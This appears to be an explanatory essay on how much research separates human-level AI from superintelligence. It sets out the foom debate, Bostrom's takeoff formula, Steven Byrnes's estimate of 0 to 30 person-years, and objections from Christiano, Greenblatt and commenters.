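# How much research separates human-level AI from superintelligence: the "brain in a box" argument and its critics

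## The question and how it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out how to do what people can do, including long projects, without human help. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to ASI, but they disagree about how much more research that would take, with estimates ranging from almost none to millions of person-years. The amount affects how much warning the world would get and whether anyone could study the intermediate systems before ASI arrived.

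### Terms

Authors differ in how much an AI must be able to do to count as AGI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to future AI, sets a high standard in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). By his definition, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human intervention. Neither AGI nor ASI has to know very much at the outset. He imagines a superintelligence that has never come across cryptocurrency but, after a day of reading and playing with the code, understands it better than any expert does.

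A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of human writing how to continue text. In this debate, the term also covers models that handle images, later training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the tools engineers build around a model. Byrnes attributes nearly all the power of LLMs to imitation learning, training a system to produce what people produced in the same context. He thinks people learn from one another differently. Someone who doesn't understand a remark usually notices and says "huh?", and doesn't simply repeat the remark when the same situation comes up again.

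Takeoff is the period, measured in calendar time, in which AI goes from a stated starting point to ASI. Foom is a very fast takeoff confined to one project. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay critical of the idea, describes it as a rise from the capability of one human to that of a civilization within days or hours. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. Writers often treat it as the cause of foom, as that essay does, but foom can also happen without it. If very little research remains, a few humans can finish it quickly with no help from the machine, as Byrnes expects.

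### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think. The best-known version is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which other writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

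Good's argument begins with a machine that already exceeds every human, so it does not address how much research separates an AI of ordinary human ability from that machine. It also leads to an intelligence explosion only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement.

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated this premise in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts along with later material. Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, which did not improve natural selection, and human brains produced science, which has not yet redesigned the brain. With rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, the improving process itself kept working at a roughly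 constant rate. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own source code would change this, because it would improve the process as well as the product. He compared the change to a labourer with a wheelbarrow whose speed, instead of staying constant, rises in proportion to the distance already covered, so that the distance grows exponentially rather than linearly. He expected a self-improving AI's progress to stay flat below some threshold of ability and go "FOOM" above it.

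Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the right ideas decades early, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having outpaced anyone. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Edinburgh gained something from joining the Industrial Revolution early, but it did not take over the world, as other places copied and traded.

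The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" appears in the transcript of the two men's 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky used it for a scenario in which a small programming team finds some new deep insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI in its basement that is smart enough to reprogram itself. He said that someone else, whom he did not name, had coined the phrase and that he had stolen it.

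At Jane Street, Yudkowsky and Hanson came close to estimating how much work remained. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's account of causality, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He cited biological evidence: the whole human body runs on some thirty thousand genes, and chimpanzees, who do no science, have almost the same brain areas as people. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from its content. He said few people would move to a new city in the desert with a better street plan than New York's, because people value a city mainly for what is already there. He also pointed to Eurisko, a self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat that improved itself for a while and then stalled, in Lenat's view because it knew too little. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had since spent years adding knowledge to a successor, Cyc, which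 had not taken off either. Two programs by one researcher are weak evidence for either position. Insights also don't take a fixed number of person-years, so agreeing on how many were needed would not have settled how long the work would take. Hanson did grant that Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of being right and that somebody should work on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the matter into a formula:

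Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. When it is high, a lot of skilled work yields a small gain. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative", since nobody has settled how to quantify any of its three terms. It still distinguishes two routes to a fast takeoff, which are a lot of skilled effort on a system that is not too hard to improve and modest effort on a system that is very easy to improve.

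Recalcitrance often rises as researchers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are quick again because so few places remain. He also described a case very close to the basement scenario, in which human-level AI arrives late because programmers have long missed one key insight. When they find it, the AI might leap from below human level to far above it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post about this chapter, objected that one could make the same argument about any technology, and that such leaps seem to be rare on a large scale. The objection is fair as a statement about base rates, but it does not show whether AI is one of the exceptions.

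Optimization power can change as well. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system improves mainly through its own actions. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how far an ordinary technology company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement then comes about 1.0005 times as fast, and feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter.

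### Person-years, calendar time and dates

Bostrom's formula becomes more useful for the present question after a small rearrangement. Let O be the number of researchers at work, all of equal ability, and let R be the person-years it takes to raise the system's intelligence, I, by one unit. Then dI/dt = O/R, and so O dt = R dI. Adding up both sides from the starting point to ASI gives

∫ O dt = ∫ R dI

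On the right stands the total effort that the crossing demands, which is the research gap in person-years. On the left stands the workforce multiplied by the time it spends. The gap therefore fixes only the product of the two. Anyone who wants the length of the takeoff must also know how many researchers there will be and how good they are. (All this assumes that the difficulty depends only on the level already reached, which is a simplification.)

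If we ignore coordination losses, the time needed to close a research gap is its size in person-years divided by the number of workers. A gap of 30 person-years takes 15 people two years to close. A gap of one million person-years takes 5,000 people 200 years, but it takes a million AI workers of equal ability only one year. So a gap more than thirty thousand times as large can produce a shorter takeoff.

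The division gives a lower bound on the time needed, which becomes unrealistic at the extremes. Thirty person-years spread over a million workers comes to about sixteen minutes, but real projects lose time to coordination, and adding workers doesn't speed up some steps. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that a round of self-improvement requires a better design and then a new training run, so the available computing power limits how short the round can be. Even Byrnes, who expects training to need little computing power, allows a couple of weeks for a run from scratch to adult human level.

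The date of arrival is a separate quantity, because it includes the wait before the takeoff starts. Byrnes estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of takeoff, with arrival "probably" 5 to 25 years away when he wrote in 2025. A person can thus expect superintelligence to come late and still expect it to come suddenly. A large research gap can also go with a short takeoff. By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast built around LLMs, has a gap of millions of person-years, yet the world in it changes radically over months because optimization power rises even faster than recalcitrance. Slow progress today is therefore weak evidence of a slow takeoff, and a takeoff being short is no evidence that the gap is small.

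### Where the count begins

An estimate of the research gap also needs a starting point, and authors use at least four.

| Starting point | What AI can do at that moment | What the estimate still has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A method that looks irrelevant to AGI | Toy demonstrations and a few niche uses | The climb to human level and everything above it |
| Human-level AGI | Roughly what an ordinary adult can do | The climb from human level to ASI |
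| An automated coder | The programming in AI research, while people choose what to try | The judgement that research needs, then the rest of the way |
| Full automation of AI research | All the work of AI research, without people | The way from an automated research staff to ASI |

Byrnes starts counting the earliest, when a new kind of AI first does something impressive that points towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market. He thinks that very shortly before then, the method will look as marginal as probabilistic programming, which today has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. LLMs passed his starting point long ago. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years leaves out all the earlier work, which he believes is most of the work, so it doesn't measure how much research it takes to invent the new kind of AI.

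Bostrom's takeoff starts later and ends at a higher level. It begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined intelligence. An AI could outperform every individual human in every field, and so meet the usual definition of ASI, well before reaching that level.

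Suppose, for illustration, that a line of research takes 900 person-years to get from its first impressive result to human-level AGI, and 100 more to reach ASI. An author who measures from the first impressive result reports a gap of 1,000 person-years, while one who measures from human level reports 100, even though they agree about the whole course of the research. If both instead reported 100 from those different starting points, they would seem to agree, but the first author would expect the whole course to take a tenth as long as the second would.

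The gaps between the starting points also depend on the route to ASI. An LLM might become an excellent programmer years before it can run a company, in which case the automated coder comes long before AGI. Byrnes expects the AI he has in mind to become good at AI research through a competence that carries over into every other domain, so the automated coder, the automated researcher and AGI would all arrive at nearly the same time. The choice among those three starting points therefore hardly affects the estimate on his route, but it could change the estimate a great deal for LLMs.

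Forecasters need to define the unit as carefully as the starting point, because once AI does most of the research, a year of work by one AI may be worth more or less than a year of work by one person. If a million AI workers match human researchers in quality and run at ten times their speed, they supply ten million person-years every year, so forecasters who count AI workers also need to give their speed and skill. Byrnes compares his 0 to 30 person-years with the millions in *AI 2027* and describes both as covering the same gap in capabilities. That comparison is sound only if the *AI 2027* figure starts from when LLMs first became impressive and each of its person-years means a year of work at human speed and quality.

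## Byrnes's case for a gap of 0 to 30 person-years

Byrnes's estimate of the research gap, 0 to 30 person-years, is close to the smallest possible. He published it in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, and it applies to "brain-like AGI", his name for a future AI whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the human brain's. People are trying to build one, but nobody has succeeded, and Byrnes hopes nobody will at least until somebody has a much better plan for making it safe.

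### What the estimate covers

Byrnes counts the person-years of research from the new method's first "impressive and proto-AGI-ish" result to ASI. A system would be impressive enough if it could help with research on bioweapons or AI safety, or if it were "visibly intelligent". By then many people should also believe that the method leads to AGI.

LLMs already do most of these things, so a new method that did them worse would impress hardly anyone. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes clarified that he means the research between "doing impressive things that LLMs can't do" and ASI, so his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years excludes any work done before the new method outperforms LLMs.

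The starting point therefore depends on what LLMs can already do. A program that wrote competent essays would have astonished people in 2015 but not in 2026. As LLMs improve, the new method must do more before the count starts, so the remaining gap shrinks even if the method doesn't change. The estimate is small partly because of this definition, and the same course of research would show a larger gap in a world without LLMs.

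Byrnes is much more confident that the gap is small than he is in the figure of 0 to 30 person-years. He introduces the figure with "I dunno, maybe" and doesn't calculate it from anything.

### A simple core, with the brain as proof

Byrnes starts by claiming that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that LLMs lack. He thinks LLM developers make up for the missing core with workarounds that take huge amounts of computing power and research. If he is right, other people's forecasts of millions of person-years can't be used to estimate the research needed to reach ASI once the core is found, because they measure how hard it is to get there without it.

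Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles vision, language, movement and reasoning. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from experience. The idea dates from the 1970s. He told Liron Shapira in an August 2025 podcast interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he picked it up around 2019 from Jeff Hawkins. Hawkins was saying then that he had nearly worked out the algorithm and would build AGI with it. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins about the uniform cortex but doubts that Hawkins is close to the algorithm.

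For readers who don't accept a uniform cortex, *Foom & Doom 1* offers the kind of biological evidence Yudkowsky used at Jane Street. The brain's algorithm must fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Byrnes adds that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that had evolved on the African savannah.

All this is good evidence that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists and that researchers don't have it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could do anything the cortex does, including founding a company.

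The evidence is weaker on how simple the algorithm is, since even a small genome has room for many separate mechanisms. When Shapira suggested that natural selection built human intelligence easily, Byrnes answered that the evidence was mixed. Vertebrates have lived for some 500 million years without producing another technological species, and he did not know why elephants and orcas never became one. He also did not know how many of the necessary pieces our ancestors' brains already happened to have. He expects AGI to arrive with "sort of one big missing piece", but he granted that reasonable people disagree about how many ingredients are still missing.

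Byrnes argues that the core could be simple and still undiscovered, because simple ideas can be very hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, yet its proof may turn out to be elegant. People were confused for decades about how to infer cause and effect before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely delayed for years by the lack of a breakthrough that was possible all along, and he lists only a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

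He also suggested to Shapira that brain-like AGI may resemble the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. People kept reinventing the transform because it is the natural way to do the job. If brain-like AGI is likewise the natural algorithm for carrying out ambitious projects, quite different lines of research could arrive at it. Byrnes called this just a possibility.

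### How an AI learns a new job

Byrnes contrasts three views of how AI will take up a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do research and development to fit the AI to the task. People who expect LLMs to become AGI reply that other AIs will do that research and development. Byrnes thinks it won't be needed. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design figures out how. He expects copies of a single AGI design to do the same.

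Byrnes applies the contrast to robotics as well. Economists think people must invent good algorithms for controlling robots, and the LLM camp thinks AIs will invent them. Byrnes thinks an AGI will already be such an algorithm. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, without a research project first.

The estimate in person-years depends on whether every occupation needs its own development work. If it does, the total becomes very large, even when AIs do the work. If one AI can learn any occupation, that effort counts as the finished AI's learning time instead of as research. Part of the difference between 30 person-years and several million therefore comes from what people count as research. The rest is a disagreement about learning speed, since Byrnes expects the finished AI to learn a new field in about a day.

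A commenter who took the LLM view saw no important distinction here, because in either case some process turns an AI that can't do the job into one that can. Byrnes replied that to get an AI to run a restaurant, he expects LLM researchers to collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs and train on them, or to build a simulated restaurant. No human owner learned the trade that way. Such projects can be slow or expensive, and sometimes the necessary data doesn't exist. His reply applies to LLMs that need new training data for each new job, but it would be much weaker against LLMs that could learn lastingly from experience while in use.

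### Why the method stays unimpressive until late

Byrnes argues that the first impressive results will come very late in the research, which doesn't follow from a simple core alone. LLMs gain powerful abilities early by imitating human text, then hit a ceiling where human knowledge ends. Brain-like AGI has to build its understanding from scratch instead, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go without studying human games. Before it can impress anyone, it must use language and do worthwhile intellectual work that LLMs can't do. Every obstacle to ASI that Byrnes can imagine would also have stopped the method from getting that far.

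Byrnes uses children to illustrate how brain-like AGI would differ from LLMs. Children who grow up with a grammatical language learn it, and those who grow up without one create their own, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM that had never encountered grammatical text would not start producing it. If brain-like AGI learns language the way those children did, the same ability would make it useful and let it go beyond its teachers. That makes it quite plausible that it would progress quickly from being useful to being original. The example is weaker evidence that it would then quickly become superintelligent, since the children who invented a language had ordinary human minds.

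In Liron Shapira's February 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Shapira and Byrnes compared LLMs to airplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes pointed out that inventing the heat tile does not improve airplanes and produces almost nothing of economic use. He therefore worries about obscure AI research that people dismiss because it does not improve LLMs. The comparison explains how progress could stay hidden, but it fits the history of rockets badly, because armies used rockets as weapons centuries before one reached orbit.

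### Room above human level, and the missing bottleneck

Byrnes sees many ways to improve an AI once it works as well as a human brain. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make it care about ideas and getting things done rather than the status and gossip that people often care about. They could also copy it, merge what the copies have learned, and let the copies exchange thoughts far faster than people can talk. Byrnes told Shapira that if human-level AI is possible, so are a million such AIs, each running a hundred times faster than a person. Together they would do a hundred million years of thinking every year.

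Most of these improvements need chips or ordinary engineering more than new ideas, so Byrnes adds little research to get from human-level AI to ASI. Copying an AI and running it faster produce more thought, but ASI must also think better. For that, he relies on larger brains and on more of whatever makes geniuses "tower over" ordinary people. Nobody yet knows how much either would help.

Byrnes then takes up an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. The objection is that developers will use speed and copying as early as they can, to make up for whatever the AI does badly, rather than wait until it reaches human level. An AI that reasons worse than a person might match human results by running a thousand fast copies. By the time it reached human level, it would already be relying on those advantages, so they could not take it far beyond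 that level.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies with a challenge to name the bottleneck that would make takeoff gradual. It would have to be slow to fix. It would also have to let the new method do impressive things on the way to AGI, yet keep it from becoming ASI during hundreds of person-years of experiments. One can argue that any single easy improvement won't be the bottleneck because something else will, but this can't be true of every improvement, since something has to be the slow one. Byrnes writes that he can't see what it would be. He admits in a footnote that there might be ten thousand small bottlenecks instead of one large one, and for that case he relies on his argument that intelligence has a simple core.

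Byrnes is right that a gradual takeoff needs a cause. He can't think of one, but that is weaker evidence, because nobody has seen the algorithm and so nobody knows its defects. One commenter suggested that early versions might need a thousand times more computing power than the brain, and that closing this difference would take a while. The challenge also doesn't support his upper figure of 30 person-years. If no bottleneck could survive hundreds of person-years of work, that only limits the gap to hundreds of person-years, perhaps ten times his figure.

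Byrnes also thinks that a "neuroscience overhang" will keep researchers from staying stuck for long. Neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, but AI developers can make little use of them because nobody has the overall picture. Once people understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, he claims, they will quickly see what each detail is for and can copy any trick they still lack.

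The overhang would make late discoveries take much less work than early ones, and the estimate depends heavily on this. But Byrnes offers little argument for the overhang, and gives no example of a field where an outline let researchers turn a mass of old findings into working engineering. Whether the overhang helps also depends on how the breakthrough comes. Byrnes allows that someone might reinvent the brain's method without studying the brain. A team that did so by tinkering with software would have to notice that its program matched the cortex before the papers could help.

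### From a small gap to a sudden arrival

Byrnes derives his takeoff estimate of 0 to 2 years from the small research gap. The lower figure would apply if the whole takeoff happened within a single training run. A brain-like AI starts training knowing nothing and becomes more capable as the run goes on. The first run to produce anything impressive might continue to ASI, perhaps in the same week. The research gap would then be zero, because the researchers would only have to let the run continue.

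Slow training could lengthen this period, but Byrnes doubts it will, partly because he expects training to need very little computing power. He also thinks researchers will have made the method fast before it becomes impressive, since nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of work on the code could make much shorter. People could choose to go slowly, but he thinks that would require one group with a long lead and excellent secrecy, and would realistically add months, not years.

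Byrnes also expects ASI to arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to much use. He thinks it will be no good for serious intellectual work until shortly before ASI. Its developers won't need early revenue to pay for data centres, and their engineers will gain more by improving the AI than by preparing the current version for customers, since the obvious improvements will be so large. Worries about safety or the AIs' welfare may delay deployment further. Byrnes isn't even sure that the developers will use the AI much in their own work. ASI would then appear in a world much like today's, apart from better chips and better LLMs. In the 2026 interview with Shapira, he said he expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss.

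The argument about deployment depends on the gap being as small as Byrnes says. Two years is short enough for a team to prefer improving its AI to selling it, but over ten years most teams would need money and would have something to sell.

### Takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes's argument does not require the AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's formula, he expects recalcitrance to stay low from the first impressive result to ASI, so a small, constant amount of human effort is enough.

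Ten researchers would need 18 months to close a gap of 15 person-years. If the AI became an excellent AI researcher after 12 months and finished the rest in a week, it would save them a little under six months. This is what Byrnes means when he says that recursive self-improvement would only clip off the end of an already short period. If the gap were 3,000 person-years, the same ten people would need 300 years, and the time to reach superintelligence would depend almost entirely on whether AI could take over the work.

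Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point, though he largely agrees with him otherwise. He reads Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as arguing that human brains are extremely inefficient and human institutions even more so, so AI would be far better than people at AI research and would improve itself rapidly. Byrnes thinks the critical part is over by the time AI is that good at AI research, because he expects it to be just as skilled at everything else. He imagines Yudkowsky replying that an army of superhuman researchers would make itself even more powerful. Byrnes agrees, but questions whether that would matter by then.

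If self-improvement stalls because each improvement in AI is harder than the last, Yudkowsky's argument becomes much weaker, while Byrnes's is almost unaffected. Byrnes's case for a fast takeoff depends instead on the gap being small. If the gap were thousands of person-years, his case would also require self-improvement or a very large number of researchers.

### Does a simple core imply a short gap?

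A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the brain's abilities might come from, say, 20 separate innovations. That many would easily fit in the genome, and the layers of the cortex alone look complicated enough to involve six. Researchers might find some of them, build an impressive but limited AI, and then need a great deal of work to find the rest. In the meantime, they might have an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one about as able as an unskilled person.

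If each of the 20 innovations takes 50 person-years to find and the AI becomes impressive after the twelfth, the remaining gap is 400 person-years. Even if it becomes impressive only after the nineteenth, the gap is 50, which is still above Byrnes's upper limit of 30. A simple core is therefore not enough to support his estimate. Either the AI must also remain unimpressive until every important idea is in place, or the last ideas must take much less research than the earlier ones.

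The commenter also argued that partial versions of the brain's algorithm would be useful. Evolution works by small steps, and each step has to help the animal that carries it, so the algorithm can't have been useless until its twentieth part was in place. The commenter acknowledged that one innovation might still account for most of the value.

Byrnes answered that evolution is irrelevant because his count starts only once an AI is already impressive. He argued that many parts of the brain are essential, and that an AI lacking any of them would not be impressive. This is a fair answer to the argument from evolution, since a mouse's brain is very useful to a mouse, but software with a mouse's abilities would do little to impress people who already have LLMs. Another commenter added that engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. The steam engine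 developed from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

His answer is less convincing for the AI that resembles an unskilled person. Such an AI could learn a job by doing it, which Byrnes thinks LLMs can't do the way people can, so it would pass his starting point while still short of superintelligence. He can reply that an unskilled person and a genius have the same brain design. That is true of people, who all have the full set of parts, but an AI might perform like an unskilled person because it lacked a part, which its developers would then have to find.

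His remarks on the Riemann hypothesis and on Pearl also weaken his case here. He uses them to show that a simple idea can escape good researchers for decades, which explains why nobody has found the core. But the last idea needed could take just as long to find. By his own account, neuroscientists have already spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex without success. The gap can be 30 person-years or less only if the final stretch requires no discovery of that kind. Byrnes does describe that stretch as "just a bit more iteration and putting pieces together", but apart from the overhang he gives little reason why it should be so easy.

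Byrnes makes a stronger case that the first success will come late than that little research will remain after it. An AI that learns without imitating people may well look unimpressive for a long time, and it may become useful and original at nearly the same moment. So a gap far smaller than the one for LLMs would not be surprising. But his limit of 30 person-years rests mostly on his own judgement of how brains work.

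### His position in 2026

Byrnes still held this view in February 2026, when he told Shapira that he expected the next kind of AI to go from something almost nobody has heard of to radical superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year", with or without self-improvement. He admitted that LLMs are probably more powerful than he would have guessed if pressed earlier. He also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", because they may keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. Neither concession affects his claim about the research gap, which concerns a different kind of AI.

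In the same conversation he declined to describe in detail how the better learning algorithm might work, because he thinks the world isn't ready for it. This makes sense if he is right about the danger, but it also means outsiders can't check the opinions about the brain that much of his confidence is based on.

Byrnes's one substantial addition to *Foom & Doom 1* is a July 2026 note about LLMs as a precedent. A commenter had objected that the core of an LLM is also simple enough for a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get from there to the LLMs of 2025. Byrnes looked into the history of those improvements and considers the usual story, in which a long series of small algorithmic gains made LLMs vastly more efficient, somewhat misleading. So far as it is true, he attributes the gains to LLMs' heavy dependence on data and computing power, which he does not expect brain-like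 AGI to share.

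## The case that weaker versions come first

Critics of Byrnes's estimate can accept that a new kind of AI will replace LLMs and still doubt that it will already be powerful when people first notice it. They expect the new method to work poorly and be expensive at first. Companies would use this early version, and for months or years the world would have AI that is impressive but well short of ASI. Paul Christiano made the general argument in 2018. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied it to Byrnes's case in his 2025 comments on *Foom & Doom 1*.

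### Christiano's argument and his test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued from how technologies usually develop that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that has already had a large effect. Many teams will be looking because there is so much money to be made, and they will use the worse AI as soon as it is profitable. A sudden leap would happen only if one step brought a huge improvement or every team missed a valuable product within its reach.

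Christiano turned this into a testable prediction, which *Foom & Doom 1* quotes. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So if Christiano is right, AI that is not yet superintelligent will make the economy grow about six times as fast as it does today for four years. Byrnes expects ASI to come before any such period of growth.

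Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he also said it meant that AI would have a larger impact sooner. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky found this description disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Both descriptions can be true. If one forecaster expects ASI in 2035 with little effect beforehand, and another expects large effects in 2040 and ASI in 2045, the second expects AI to transform the economy five years before ASI, but five years after the first expects it to.

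In the essay, Christiano also answers the argument from chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky used at Jane Street and Byrnes still uses. The argument is that if a small change to an ape's brain produced science, a small change to an AI might do something similar. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so they were much worse at it than they needed to be, and a slight change in what evolution favoured could bring a large gain. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should pick up such gains as they go. This reply is good where developers know what to change, but it is weaker against Byrnes, who thinks they are missing an idea and can't select for something they have not thought of.

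Christiano's test measures economic growth, so takeoff could be slow by his test even if the research gap is small. LLMs might double world output in four years, after which a brain-like AI might go from obscurity to ASI with 20 person-years of work. Christiano's prediction would then have passed his test, and Byrnes would still have been right about the gap. In an online exchange with Byrnes in 2023, Christiano said that if AI short of AGI transformed the world first, he would call that a slow takeoff and would care much less about what Byrnes calls AGI. So predicting a fast takeoff in his sense also means predicting that earlier AI won't change the world very much.

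### A poor and costly first version

Greenblatt thinks Byrnes should have answered a much stronger objection, that researchers will have a weaker version of a new AI method before they have the complete one. Byrnes instead responds to the related objection that someone would already have found a better kind of AI if one existed.

He also takes up Byrnes's challenge to name the bottleneck that could keep an impressive AI from becoming ASI, and suggests efficiency. To match top experts, the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, while already beating them at some tasks. If researchers made the method three times as efficient every year, closing that gap would take a little over six years. At ten times a year, it would take three.

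Such an AI would be too expensive for a basement team but affordable for a large company. One rough estimate from the same discussion is that the computation of a human lifetime would cost about $200,000 in 2025, so a method that needed a thousand times as much would cost about $200 million per training run. Greenblatt therefore predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If so, the big laboratories will have had powerful AI for some time before the basement team succeeds.

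Large clusters also support the case for a fast takeoff, as Greenblatt partly concedes. If the data centres built for LLMs are still available when the new method arrives, its developers can scale it up quickly. A laboratory that saw a promising result on ten chips could repeat the experiment on ten thousand within weeks. Plentiful chips thus allow the first impressive result to come earlier, while the algorithm is still poor, but they also speed up the progress that follows. They lengthen the takeoff only if somebody runs the method on a large cluster at that early stage. Byrnes thinks nobody will, because the method will look irrelevant. Greenblatt's prediction depends on at least one well-funded group seeing promise in a method that LLMs still outperform.

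Byrnes suggests that a rough understanding of the brain would suddenly make thousands of old neuroscience papers useful. Greenblatt calls this neuroscience overhang "possible, but unlikely", especially before AI can automate AI research. If efficiency is the slow part, the overhang is the main thing that could speed it up without much new work, so their different views of it explain a good part of their disagreement.

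### Mixing the new method with LLMs

Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones. With nearly every kind of AI so far, engineers have been able to combine learning from human examples with learning by trial and error. People don't learn by imitation on nearly the scale that LLMs do, but Greenblatt sees no reason why a brain-like AI couldn't. If its developers modified the algorithm slightly and trained it to imitate the best human data using 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), it would probably perform better than without that training. It would then become useful earlier, and at a lower level of underlying ability, which would make the takeoff more gradual.

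Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat what Bob said in a situation the next time she is in it. Byrnes thinks the module would get in the way of her understanding. Predicting what Bob would say is certainly helpful, but Byrnes counts that as a different kind of learning. He added that such a hybrid would probably be no better than an LLM, in which case it doesn't concern him, since his count would not have started.

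Greenblatt did not accept the picture of Alice. LLMs that train on random code from the internet get better at all kinds of other things, which is hard to explain as repetition. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether learning from human data is called imitation or prediction, as long as it helps the AI climb steadily through the human range. The commenter who proposed the 20 innovations argued that people also learn a great deal from other people, and that this process, whatever it is called, may slow down near the level of the teachers, much as imitation does.

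Greenblatt has the stronger argument on one point. Byrnes shows that a crude form of imitation would harm a human learner, but engineers can try many less crude forms and keep whichever works. Hybrids that stay below LLMs don't count against Byrnes's claim, because his definition excludes them. But a hybrid slightly better than the best LLM would start his count of the research left before superintelligence, and there might still be a lot left.

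He also doubts hybrids because he thinks the important mechanism still to be discovered is in the cortex. In his view, the brain's other parts offer LLM developers either nothing useful or nothing new. Developers already know, for example, about feedback loops and about learning from the difference between expected and actual rewards. If so, no valuable pieces of the brain are left to add to an LLM one at a time. Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, guessed instead that the cortex does roughly what an LLM does and that LLMs lack what the other parts do. On that guess, the first brain-like AI would be an LLM with additions, and it would probably improve gradually.

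### What evolution says about partial versions

The argument that evolution built the brain's algorithm from perhaps 20 separately useful innovations gives some support for expecting partial versions. How much depends on whether the innovations are equally valuable, and the commenter granted that they may not be. If one of them supplies most of the benefit, the order in which researchers find them matters more than their number. Progress would jump early if they found that one first, with many smaller gains afterward. If they found it last, the jump would come after a long period of disappointing results, which is close to Byrnes's account.

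The commenter who compared copying the brain to copying a steam engine also suggested that rat brains may already use every fundamental insight behind human intelligence. To get from rats to humans, evolution had to protect a larger brain against cancer and grow extra blood vessels to feed it. A software engineer could instead change one number in a program and buy more chips. In that case, a weaker version would come first, as Christiano and Greenblatt say, but it would have the abilities of a rat. Few people would recognise it as the forerunner of superintelligence, and little research would separate it from something far more capable.

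So a weaker version makes the takeoff gradual only if it is good enough at something people value for them to notice it, and only if improving it takes substantial work.

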